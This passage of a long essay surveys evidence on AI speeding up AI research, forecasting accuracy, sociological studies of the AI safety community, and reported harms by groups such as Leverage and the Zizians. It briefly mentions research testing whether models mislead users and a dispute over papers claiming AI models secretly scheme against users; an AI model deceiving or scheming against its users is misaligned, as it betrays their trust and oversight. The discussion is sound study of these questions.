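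In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments, a skill the feedback loop needs. The model being tested designed experiments for an open-ended research problem and drew conclusions, while a second AI, the same in every test, wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. They compared 20 models on eight problems with the best human attempt on each, from a pool of 24 experts. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). The model's average run cost about a thirtieth as much as a human's.

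This advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the models' final scores kept doubling every 14.6 months. Both trends are possible if scores flatten out late in a run. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 80 after 40 hours and is barely improving by then. A model that reaches 80 after 17 hours might finish on 84, having used far less computing to match the expert but ending only slightly ahead. People who expect an explosion and sceptics can therefore each find a figure to cite in these results.

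TasteVal supports Davidson's answer to the objection about chips, because it is evidence that AI can get more out of each experiment. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems in advance, and deciding what to work on may be harder to automate and is certainly harder to measure. For a test called TASTE, Anthropic compiled 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and recorded which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. It estimated that human researchers would agree with those preferences only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

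A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus wrote in a personal capacity that a very large part of the acceleration appears to come from using computing more efficiently rather than having more of it (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). This makes it more plausible that software alone could drive rapid progress, although the companies' supply of chips was also growing.

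All this is good evidence that AI now speeds up the research that improves AI. It doesn't settle whether each improvement will make the next one come sooner, because growth that will explode and growth that will level off look much the same early on.

### From fast progress to explosion and catastrophe

A forecast is strong evidence for a theory only if rival theories predicted something else. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides a good test. It covers forecasts that 421 people made at the start of 2025 about AI progress that year. Most of them had short timelines and serious worries about AI.

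| | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

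The forecasters predicted AI's results on most of the tests well, but they expected half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. People who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Ege Erdil thinks AI could do very well on such tests while AGI is still decades away.

Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion a 20% chance, and the test results of 2025 were 80% likely if an explosion is coming and 70% likely if it isn't. The results should then raise the 20% only to about 22%. A year in which AI companies doubled their research speed and then doubled it again in half the time would be much stronger evidence, because people who expect a gradual transformation have said this won't happen.

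Evidence for an intelligence explosion would not be evidence that it would end in catastrophe. *AI 2027* has a superintelligence in both of its endings, but it kills everyone in only one of them. Even if every date in the story proved correct, readers would know no more about which ending to expect. In November 2026 OpenAI published years of data on how well its models predict text, a measure of their general ability. Yudkowsky responded, in a remark Mowshowitz also quotes, that nobody had predicted which skills would appear at which level of performance. If he is right, a forecaster could correctly predict how fast models improve at predicting text and still not know when AI becomes dangerous.

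The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs will kill everyone only once they are able to, so a year without a catastrophe fits their view as well as it fits their critics'.

People also remember forecasts selectively. Kokotajlo became well known partly because of his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. He and his colleagues point out that he predicted AIs that reason step by step, limits on chip exports and $100 million training runs, all more than a year before ChatGPT. That is impressive, though the essay got other things wrong, such as how effective AI propaganda would be. But many people were writing about the future of AI in 2021. If a hundred of them had each made five yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, about three would have got all five right and become well known for it.

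Sceptics can choose their examples in the same way. Yudkowsky's forecast of a nanotechnology war is easy to mock, while forecasts that turned out too cautious attract less attention. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, published predictions for the year. By early March, her forecast for the length of tasks AI could do was already too low, as she admits in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

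The best way to check forecasts is to mark every prediction on a list drawn up beforehand. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a widely read 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who predicted AGI by 2027. Of eight major predictions, the scorecard rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided. The wrong one was that freely available models would decline. The scorecard also lists the evidence that would change each verdict.

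## What field and documentary research found

Researchers have also studied the movement by interviewing members, reading their documents and mapping who works with whom. Most of this research is about AI safety, the field devoted to preventing AI from causing disasters. Rationalists and effective altruists did much to found it, though many people now in the field are neither.

### How a conviction becomes accepted knowledge

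Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, and four colleagues from Princeton wrote the fullest account, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They describe an "AI safety epistemic community", a network of people with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, who influence what governments think about AI. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the Overthink podcast, Ahmed said they began in 2022 by looking at what the FTX Future Fund was funding. She found most of the people she interviewed "very earnest".

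The study argues that four activities hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Each can help turn a moral conviction, such as the belief that humanity ought to survive, into claims about AI that people accept as knowledge.

To advise people on how to do good with their careers, the effective altruist website 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. It also lists jobs that might help, including some at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Where AI ranks depends on a forecast. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone should rate the problem a hundred times as important as someone who says 0.1%. A student who follows this advice into AI work has in effect accepted something like the higher figure, perhaps before studying the arguments for it, and then spends her days with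 people who accept it too. On the forums, researchers post work without peer review and others quickly build on it. A guess can become required knowledge for newcomers simply because many later posts rely on it.

Forecasters express a worry as a number, such as a 5% chance of extinction. A journalist or minister can quote that number without knowing how the surveyors worded the question, and the wording can change the answer a great deal. Ahmed points out that the community now has its own polling organisations, which supply such figures to the media and policymakers, much as older institutions have always done.

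Research papers turn a broad fear into technical problems. Someone who worries that a superintelligence will deceive people can test whether a current model misleads its users, and explain in the introduction why this matters for superintelligence. The experiment may be sound while the link to superintelligence remains an assumption, but later papers can cite both. Ahmed's example is marking AI-generated text so that readers can recognise it. She thinks this is a sensible fix for a company's product, and wonders why it has to come with a story about saving humanity.

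In a prize competition, the donor chooses the question, so outsiders work on the donor's version of the problem. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its estimates about AI. The prize invited dissent, but entrants had to start from the fund's probabilities.

None of this shows that the beliefs are false, since medicine also has careers advisers, forecasts, journals and prizes. It matters more whether researchers check one another's results, and there the field looks weak. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of giving AI acceptable goals. Nine seriously discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its main result. With so few papers, the true share with independent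 checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie also judged all the papers himself.

Ahmed's study has weaknesses too. Because it starts from one donor's grants, it finds people whom he connects but reveals little about how many others work on similar problems without his money. It also appeared in a special issue on AI and power whose editors were open about their critical aims. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, they told Hendrix (2024) that they had collected papers that were struggling to get published, partly because earlier reviewers had found them too negative or too quick to generalise about people. The contributors then reviewed one another's work, so Ahmed, who notes that AI safety researchers often skip peer review, had reviewers who were likely to agree with her.

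### Public and core effective altruism

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, worked from documents. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023), she argues that effective altruism has a public face concerned with global poverty and animal welfare, and a core concerned with AI and the transhumanist future. Phrases such as "doing good" cover both, she says, because nearly everyone approves of them and they commit nobody to anything in particular. A companion paper, *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman, 2023), calls the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism".

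Gleiberman's evidence begins with the Extropians, whose hostility to government had become embarrassing by the late 1990s. In 2002 the transhumanist James Hughes advised his colleagues to drop their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technology safe and fairly distributed. The Singularity Institute was already asking donors where else a small donation could do more good, an appeal in language that effective altruists would later use. Gleiberman also compares the Extropians' goals with the projects that the FTX Future Fund wanted to pay for twenty years later, and finds them strikingly similar.

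Gleiberman gives an important role to Bostrom's 2003 paper on "astronomical waste", which argues that someone who wants to maximise the number of good lives should put safety far ahead of speed when developing technology. Bostrom calculated that colonising nearby galaxies one second earlier would allow more than 10^29 additional human lives. But if the future could last a billion years, he argued, reducing the chance of losing all of it by one percentage point is worth as much as colonising those galaxies ten million years sooner. She sees this emphasis on danger as a form of inoculation, in which people admit a project's flaws early to protect it from its critics.

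She shows that many of the same people have wanted many of the same things for decades, but it is much harder to show that their talk of safety was a tactic. Yudkowsky's writings record him changing his mind about superintelligence for reasons unrelated to publicity, and MIRI now wants to halt AI development, which would be an unlikely way to promote it. Most effective altruists also did not first hear of their movement through LessWrong.

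One effective altruist replied that the ambiguity is part of the idea. People who want to do the most good with limited resources will buy malaria nets if they think nobody can influence the distant future, and work on AI if they think somebody can. This explains how sincere people reach such different conclusions, but it doesn't settle whether recruiters told newcomers which conclusion the leaders had already reached. Gleiberman's documents can't settle that either, because they show what leaders wrote rather than what ordinary members understood. Ahmed has wondered about this too. She kept meeting people in effective altruist T-shirts and the like who told her they weren't really effective altruists and just liked the community.

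### The basilisk, Claude and an unfinished ethnography

Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich who studies religion and AI, wrote about reactions to Roko's basilisk in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018). She read the online discussion as a case of "implicit religion", in which people who consider themselves secular still reason in ways familiar from belief in God. Her material is incomplete because LessWrong's ban kept members' objections off the site, and people who were bored by the argument presumably wrote nothing. Members disagree about how to interpret the episode. In the comments on *What Just Happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, one person thought Roko's post was normal for its time and blamed Yudkowsky for overreacting. Another thought that publishing an idea one believes to be dangerous is stupid, and that publishing it without believing so is worse.

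Singler later worked with Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) examines two conversations that Shanahan had with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. The first was 43,000 words long and mainly about consciousness. The second was 14,000 words long and about the end of the world and other religious themes. Shanahan took his opening for the first from a LessWrong post and based part of the second on one by Karan Malhotra of Nous Research, a company that releases its models openly.

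They took no position on whether Claude was conscious and tried to trace where its images and ideas came from. They found likely sources in scripture, new religious movements, science fiction, the papers of small intellectual movements and the posts of little-known online communities. But Anthropic doesn't publish the text it trains Claude on, so it was easier for them to show a resemblance than to prove a source. Shanahan also steered both conversations. The conversations are evidence of which ideas a model will produce for a willing user, but not of how many people on LessWrong hold those ideas.

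Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist at Yale, has done fieldwork among the people who build such models in the Bay Area. He is interested in why they describe their own systems as beyond anyone's comprehension or control, and how they study them with methods borrowed from the human sciences and from managing workers, according to a profile from NYU's Institute for Public Knowledge, *Spencer Kaplan*. Because he watched people at work, his research could eventually test much of what Ahmed and Gleiberman claim. But he was still writing his ethnography when a Foresight Institute profile, also titled *Spencer Kaplan*, described his plans for the summer of 2026. The published articles it lists are about blockchain and the Burning Man festival.

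### How insular is AI safety?

AI ethics, a field neighbouring AI safety, concentrates on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination by hiring software and wrongful arrests based on face recognition. The two fields compete for attention and money, and Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), measured how far apart they are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. The researchers labelled each author by the terms in that author's papers and checked who had written papers together.

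Among AI safety and AI ethics researchers with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The other reported percentages imply that about 47 of every 100 collaborations were between two safety researchers, 36 were between two ethics researchers and 17 were between one of each. If researchers had chosen collaborators without regard to field, about 49 would have been between one of each. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raises the share of collaborations within one field to 90.7%.

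The divide may be less sharp than this suggests. About 51% of the authors with at least two papers used terms from both fields. The published percentages fit together exactly if the calculation has no separate category for these people, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left them out or assigned each one to a field. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to connect the fields.

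The study also covers only conference papers, not the preprints or forum posts where researchers close to the rationalists often publish. Conversely, a specialist in making software robust may count as a safety researcher without having read LessWrong. The network is therefore good evidence of a division in academic AI research, but only indirect evidence about the rationalists.

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article by Celia Ford in Transformer, describes why some AI safety research doesn't appear in conference papers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told her that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, had asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They said they already worked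 with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy, and that nobody wanted to. Researchers who want to join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, need the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

Money and friendship also connect people who might otherwise check one another's work. Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Ford reports that Bay Area safety researchers nearly all have close friends, colleagues or partners in the same offices or at the AI companies. She thinks they generally handle these conflicts of interest in good faith, but that a small circle can still mistake agreement for truth. Ford discloses that Coefficient Giving, part of the circle she criticises, is also the main funder of her magazine, *Transformer*.

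Some readers of Transformer objected that Ford's description was several years out of date. One pointed out that BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field, buys LinkedIn advertisements to find people from outside it. Another wrote that most researchers from MATS, a leading training programme, publish at a main conference, and that the British government's AI Security Institute had received twice as many good proposals for a £15 million grant scheme as it could fund. A third defended insularity, arguing that every fast-moving field is a bubble and that academic committees would only slow it down. But someone who runs an AI safety programme agreed with Ford that researchers hurry to make progress within the existing approach and spend too little time checking its assumptions.

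The recruiting is good evidence that the field is becoming more open, but weaker evidence that new arrivals will change anyone's mind, since a training programme can teach them the same assumptions. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued in 2026 that the field remains distant from the wider public, and that technical experts had raised the alarm about extinction before building a broad coalition.

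### Status and silence in Berkeley

A visitor went to Berkeley in February 2023 after a friend warned of "corrupting forces" there. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people, mostly involved in alignment, and talked more casually with about thirty. These conversations became a series of short stories about real people, under names taken mostly from Shakespeare. The interviewees checked the stories and, before publication, said whether they still agreed with them.

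"Hamlet", a young researcher, came to find mentors and collaborators. He avoids asking questions that might sound stupid because he is afraid these people will ignore him if they decide he isn't clever. "Adrian" learned that rationalists like only certain kinds of strange ideas. He thinks best by free association, but before posting on LessWrong he adds citations and rearranges his ideas into an orderly argument, so readers never see how he arrived at them. This may well improve the post, but it also means that the norms for discussion can change how members present their reasoning without changing how they reason.

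Other people kept quiet because of their friendships. "Othello" suspected that a friend's work at an AI company might help to end civilisation, but couldn't bring himself to say so to the friend without being sure. "Fang" wanted to ask whether effective altruism was doing harm, but most of his friends and colleagues belonged to the movement, and he feared they would drift away if he left. "Romeo", however, felt he had come home, because he had finally met people who took the possible end of the world seriously.

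One story, from "Aaron", is similar to Gleiberman's argument. Aaron had once run a local effective altruism group and remembered steering apparently open discussions towards conclusions the organisers had already chosen. By the time the story appeared, he no longer endorsed it, and "Hamlet" had also become less sure of his own story. The stories show that a few people in Berkeley censored themselves in 2023, although their community prides itself on saying things outright. The visitor chose some stories because they seemed typical and others because they were surprising, and didn't claim to know how common any of them were.

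### Groupthink and disagreement

Groupthink means that people in a close group stop questioning their shared beliefs because agreeing is more comfortable. Members admit the danger. In a debate about how much to defer to professional forecasters, Birnbaum wrote that the AI safety and rationalist community "isn't immune". A research team that Ford quotes alleged groupthink on one question, whether AI models secretly scheme against their users. The team argued that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the alarming papers, and compared them to scientists fifty years ago who wanted so much to believe that apes could learn language that they read too much into the apes' behavior.

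These communities disagree in public too much to be suffering badly from groupthink. Hanson and Christiano have disputed Yudkowsky's view of takeoff, and LessWrong's census respondents differ widely about the risk of a catastrophe. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which reports interviews with 17 experts in the field, found more opposition to the standard views than the interviewer had expected, although the choice of experts may have affected this. Open Philanthropy, a donor in the field, also rewarded dissent in its 2023 essay contest about AI, where both first prizes went to arguments against short timelines or a sudden takeoff.

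Most of these disputes are about when superintelligence will arrive or how dangerous it will be. The people involved already agree that it is one of the most important subjects in the world. People who doubt this have little reason to join and may leave if they do, so disagreement among members can't rule out groupthink about the beliefs that brought them together. The fairest test would be to follow members who change their minds about those beliefs and see whether they keep their jobs and friends, but nobody has done this systematically.

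One case suggests that the community tolerates sceptical opinions better than actions based on them. Ege Erdil argued for long timelines while he worked at Epoch AI, and others debated his arguments on their merits. In 2025 he and two colleagues left to found Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, and some effective altruists were furious. One suggested that research organisations should hire more carefully, but conceded that they need a range of opinions to counter bias. Another wanted the community to stay open to criticism of its assumptions about AI, but to condemn people who act too confidently on contrarian views. That rule is reasonable if the assumptions are right, but it discourages the people most likely to notice if they are wrong.

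Members have so far paid more attention to critics they know than to academics who study them. Ford's article drew long replies, some from people inside the field. The opening of Ahmed's study received three comments when someone posted it on LessWrong. One reader complained that the text was hard to get through and its main point hard to find, the poster explained that the paper was somebody else's, and the third comment was about formatting.

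## Accounts of groups that did harm

Rationalists who have hurt one another or other people have usually done so in small groups whose members lived or worked together. Most of what outsiders know about these groups comes from former members, reporters and prosecutors. Ozy Brennan's August 2025 article *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, though some of these groups seem to have done no harm. Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people for the article, including former partners and the father of a child's best friend. They talked more openly to Brennan than they would have to a stranger, but a writer this close to the subject may find it hard to judge.

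### Leverage Research

The philosopher Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011, hoping to improve the world on a very large scale, starting with a better understanding of the mind. He claimed that his "Connection Theory" explained how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. Staff drew charts of one another's minds and practised "belief reporting", in which a person firmly resolves to tell the truth and then says what they "really" believe. People could mistake a passing mood for a discovery about what they believed. Someone annoyed with their partner, for example, might report that they didn't love them, and end the relationship.

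In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, who had worked at Leverage from 2017 to 2019, published an account of her time there. She wrote that the people who probed her mind also had power over her work, that colleagues thought they might be the only ones able to save the world, and that some were seriously afraid of demons. She had symptoms of trauma long after she left.

According to Brennan, Leverage's researchers came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions and other subconscious signals, and at first they used "demon" as a metaphor for such a process. Many of them gradually came to believe that the occult was a real way to manipulate people. Even deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries meant working around somebody's beliefs about magic, and eventually rival factions used rituals to fight one another.

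Brennan's interviewees didn't blame any one person. A trainer who had broken somebody down in a six-hour session might be kept awake by panic attacks from a session of her own. Other parts of Leverage stayed fairly normal, especially those with a practical goal, such as the team that developed a cryptocurrency called Reserve. The teams kept their research secret even from one another, so the healthier ones couldn't act as a check on the rest. Leverage rarely fired anyone, and it gave its researchers housing, meals, transport and help in a mental health crisis. Some of them struggled on their own after they left.

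Anders replied to the criticism with a public letter expressing sympathy for people who had bad experiences, and Leverage held an inquiry into its early years. The inquiry found that experiences had varied widely. An organisation's inquiry into itself deserves some suspicion, but this finding matches what Brennan heard. The original project had broken up in 2019, and a much smaller organisation has kept the name.

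Belief in an imminent intelligence explosion seems to have played only a small part at Leverage. Its researchers felt that the future depended on them, but they expected to save it with psychology.

### Jessica Taylor on MIRI and CFAR

Days after Curzi's account appeared, Jessica Taylor, who had been a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, published one about MIRI and CFAR. She thought that both had some of Leverage's problems. Colleagues at MIRI believed that AGI might be only years away and that their own decisions could determine whether humanity survived. Taylor wrote that people had discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, because even discussing the question openly might make it arrive sooner. MIRI didn't make secrecy its default until 2018, after she had left. In late 2017 she had a psychotic episode, during which she believed that she was evil and had done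 terrible damage to the world. She argued that the secrecy had made things worse because it was hard to discuss her fears with anyone.

Her post drew hundreds of comments on LessWrong. Some people who knew the two organisations recognised parts of her description, while others objected that she was using the seriousness of Curzi's story to support much milder complaints. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, thought a particular circle of friends was more to blame than MIRI. He said its members encouraged one another to break down their normal ways of thinking, sometimes with drugs. He softened this criticism after talking to one of the people he had accused.

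Taylor's account is good evidence of how MIRI felt to one employee, but it can't establish what made her ill. Psychosis often begins in early adulthood, and delusions tend to draw on whatever already occupies the person, so a seminary student might fear damnation. Taylor's fears seem to have drawn their content from the expected intelligence explosion, which also gave MIRI a reason for secrecy that an ordinary research institute wouldn't have had.

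Brennan distinguishes CFAR from Leverage. CFAR sometimes blurred the line between developing its courses, managing its staff and giving therapy. But it mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and dropped techniques that didn't seem to leave people happier or better off.

### Sexual misconduct and psychological crises

In March 2023 *Bloomberg Businessweek* published a report by Ellen Huet, *The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession*. Women told her about sexual harassment and assault by men in the community. She also described people who had suffered psychological crises while preoccupied with the danger from AI. Young women who had moved to the Bay Area could lose work, housing and friends at once if they complained. Some felt the community had protected men whose work it considered important.

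Some rationalists and effective altruists replied that the report made old cases look current, because organisations had already banned several of the accused men. That is fair about the dates, but it doesn't show that the organisations acted quickly. In 2019 CFAR admitted that it had mishandled complaints about one man, the leader of a Burning Man camp called Black Lotus.

Brennan interviewed people from Black Lotus too. Its leader based much of its philosophy on a role-playing game about magicians, and taught that everyone outside the group was secretly selfish. Former members describe sexual violations and pressure to take drugs. When a follower objected to something the leader had done, he would ask a few other followers for their opinion, and if three thought he was wrong and one thought he was right, he sent the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. One member is nevertheless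 grateful to the camp, because the leader noticed his talent when he was stuck in a dead-end job and put him in charge of a dozen people.

The leader also persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would do extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. They concluded that his recovery was worth almost any amount of their time and money. People can make the same calculation about a man who works on AI safety. If his research has a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people, it is worth 8,000 lives on average, and no complaint about his behaviour will outweigh that. The calculation leaves out the people he drives away, who might have done the research as well as he does.

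Sexual misconduct happens in many professions that have nothing to do with superintelligence, so belief in superintelligence isn't needed to explain it. The belief probably matters more when somebody complains, because it gives people a moral reason to keep quiet.

### The Zizians

The Zizians are a group of about ten people whom outsiders named after Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz. LaSota, a transgender woman, moved to the Bay Area in 2016 to study the dangers of AI, according to Courthouse News' *Judge confirms trial date for 'Zizian cult' murder case* (2025). She attended rationalist events and attracted a few followers, many of them also transgender and most highly educated.

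LaSota and her followers took several rationalist ideas much further. LaSota thought killing animals was as bad as killing people, and she didn't want a superintelligence that served only human wishes. Roko's basilisk had also badly frightened her. Her followers believed that one half of the brain could sleep while the other stayed awake. They practised this, and Brennan thinks it left them less able to reason.

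The Zizians' most dangerous belief was that they should always escalate when threatened, which they derived from the rationalists' decision-theory case for never giving in to blackmail. Suppose that giving in to a threat means a loss of 10 and fighting means a loss of 1,000. If a reputation for fighting deters all but one in 200 of the people who would otherwise make threats, the average loss is 5, which is better than giving in every time. If one in ten goes ahead anyway, the average loss is 100. The policy therefore works only if nearly everyone knows about it and believes it. A landlord who wants to evict a tenant doesn't know about it, and a police officer is unlikely to back down because of it.

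LaSota fell out with MIRI and CFAR and accused them of covering up misconduct and mistreating transgender women. In November 2019 she and three others, wearing masks and robes, blocked the way into a campground in Sonoma County where CFAR was holding a reunion. Police arrested all four. One was Alexander Leatham, a promising mathematics student. Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025) describes that arrest as the point when Leatham's life began to unravel. In August 2022 LaSota faked her own death.

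By then, members were living in converted trucks on a lot in Vallejo, California, where they faced eviction. Prosecutors say that in November 2022 Leatham, Suri Dao and Emma Borhanian attacked the landlord, Curtis Lind, fracturing his skull and running a sword through his body. Lind shot Borhanian dead and wounded Leatham. Lind survived and was due to testify, but somebody killed him in January 2025. Three days later, two members got into a gunfight with border agents during a traffic stop in Vermont.

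| Who died | Whom prosecutors have charged | Latest reported state of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, a member, November 2022 | Leatham and Dao, over the attack in which Lind shot her | Trial postponed several times |
| Richard and Rita Zajko, December 2022 | Their daughter Michelle Zajko, a member | Charged in June 2026 |
| Curtis Lind, January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder | Awaiting trial in February 2026 |
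| David Maland, a border agent, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut | Pleaded not guilty; no trial date in June 2026 |
| Felix Bauckholt, a member, January 2025 | Nobody; an agent fired the shot during the gunfight | None |

Two of the six people whom news reports often count as murdered were members, shot by people they or a companion had allegedly attacked. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported in February 2026 that seven members were in jail in three states and that none of their cases had gone to trial. A California judge had halted proceedings against Dao because of doubts about Dao's fitness to stand trial (Courthouse News, *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns*, 2025). Vermont has no death penalty, but Youngblut could face execution because her case is federal. VTDigger's *Teresa Youngblut denies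 murder charge, other offenses in fatal shooting* (2025) notes that the attorney general had told prosecutors that Maland's death was the kind of case that warranted the death penalty.

The evidence against Zajko seems to be circumstantial. VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to Border Patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026) quotes the county's prosecutor as saying, "We don't have a smoking gun." He is certain that she was in the house and arranged the killings, but he doesn't know who her accomplices were or what the motive was. A neighbour's doorbell camera recorded a high-pitched voice shouting what sounds like "Mom". In a 20-page letter from jail, written more than a year before she was charged, Zajko denied killing her parents, accused rivals in a Bay Area philosophical movement of trying to discredit her, and wrote that she and her friends "aren't a murder cult" (The Philadelphia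 Inquirer, 2025).

Prosecutors haven't charged LaSota with any of the killings. Police arrested her in Maryland in February 2025 with Zajko and a third member, Daniel Blank, and she has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of possessing guns while a fugitive. The maximum sentence is 15 years (Moise, 2026, *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*), but her lawyer expected 15 to 21 months under the sentencing guidelines, and LaSota had already spent about 20 months in jail. She has since dismissed the lawyer and will represent herself (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). On 24 November 2026 the judge refused to release her before the trial, calling her a flight risk and a danger. Ngo quotes his order in *Judge denies trans death cult leader’s release*, an article openly hostile to LaSota.

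Concern about AI brought LaSota to California and helped her find followers, but none of the alleged crimes had much to do with AI. They concerned an eviction, a witness, one member's parents and a traffic stop. One of Brennan's interviewees, who knew the group, suggested that the two were indirectly connected, because people who think everything they do affects the fate of the world may stop noticing which events are serious, and a gunfight with the police may seem no more unusual to them than an argument about the washing-up.

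Brennan goes further and says the decision theory was the real reason for the violence. As evidence, Brennan points out that the Zizians had argued for the theory for years, and that Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so she could hardly have controlled him. But Snyder knew at least one other member, since he and Youngblut had applied for a marriage licence. Brennan concedes that the group has no former members to interview, which makes any account of what went on inside it speculative. The trials may provide better evidence if they take place.

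### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It set fire to a gate but hurt nobody. Soon afterwards, police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly threatening to burn down the building. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, among other offences.

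They said he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction by AI and listed the names and addresses of people who run or invest in AI companies. If the document is his, his motive was almost certainly connected with AI. His lawyer said he had been in a mental health crisis, which could also be true. The charges don't establish either point, and there is no sign that anybody helped him or told him to do it.

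He had also joined PauseAI's public Discord chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and said that he had held no position in the group and had posted no explicit call for violence on the server. Anyone can join the server, so his membership shows what interested him but not that PauseAI influenced him. Altman published a photograph of his family, hoping it would discourage another attacker, and asked people to tone down their language about AI.

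Some of the movement's critics thought the attack was a natural result of telling people that AI companies are about to kill everyone. Yudkowsky had faced this charge before. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, he wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban on dangerous AI. He has since insisted that he was arguing for law, backed by force as other laws are. He says violence by individuals is wrong, and also useless because a company whose boss was killed would appoint another and its competitors would carry on.

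That is a good practical argument, but it may not persuade somebody who is desperate or ill. It also leaves the belief in place, as it should if the belief is true. A doctor who discovers an epidemic should still announce it, even if a frightened person might attack the laboratory it came from. The attack gives people who warn about extinction a strong reason to say plainly and often that violence won't help, as PauseAI already did. Fear of superintelligence seems to have influenced somebody's actions more directly in this case than in any of the others.

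### Brennan's explanation

Brennan begins with the Sequences, which seem to promise that readers can learn to think better, solve their problems and join the small elite that will decide humanity's future. People who arrive expecting this find a friendly crowd with a few techniques they could have learned from a statistics course and a good therapy workbook. Some are disappointed and look for someone who will keep the promise. Brennan doesn't accuse Yudkowsky of wanting that role, and notes that he has stayed out of most efforts to organise the community and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him.

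The promise appeals most to people with serious problems. Many members of the groups that did harm were mentally ill, unemployed or barely able to afford a place to sleep. A disproportionate number were transgender, and some transgender people have lost the support of their families. Members without savings or friends outside the group may have to stay when it mistreats them, while others can leave, which could explain why people remember the same group so differently.

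Belief in imminent danger from AI adds to the pressure. If AGI is coming soon and will kill everyone unless people make a heroic effort, an ordinary career seems pointless. But most people lack the skills to work on AI safety. Some are rejected repeatedly, and others join any project that claims to help. Those who think that depression or procrastination is stopping them from saving the world may agree to almost any treatment for it.

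The treatment often consisted of talking. When Brennan asked about an ordinary day, people from the troubled groups described endless conversations about psychology and about one another. One remembered tense ten-hour discussions of whether eating the last chip meant someone intended to let down their comrades. By contrast, residents of Benton House, the first rationalist group house, remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job and scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. Mike Blume arrived there depressed, lonely and out of work, and he too got out of bed because he thought the future of the universe depended on it. He now works as a programmer and gives to charity.

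His case shows that neither vulnerability nor belief in the cause is enough to ruin a group. Brennan thinks practical goals protect people because they can check whether a program runs, but no test could disprove a theory about a housemate's hidden motives. This is plausible, but the causation could also run the other way. Groups that are already falling apart have more to talk about, and people in a crisis find it harder to finish a program.

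Isolation removed another check, because members who saw only one another had nobody to tell them that an idea was mad. The wider community sometimes made the isolation worse. Leverage's staff, for example, got tired of defending their employer at parties and stopped going. Brennan therefore advises people to stay friends with anyone whose group seems to be going wrong, and not to make them defend the group.

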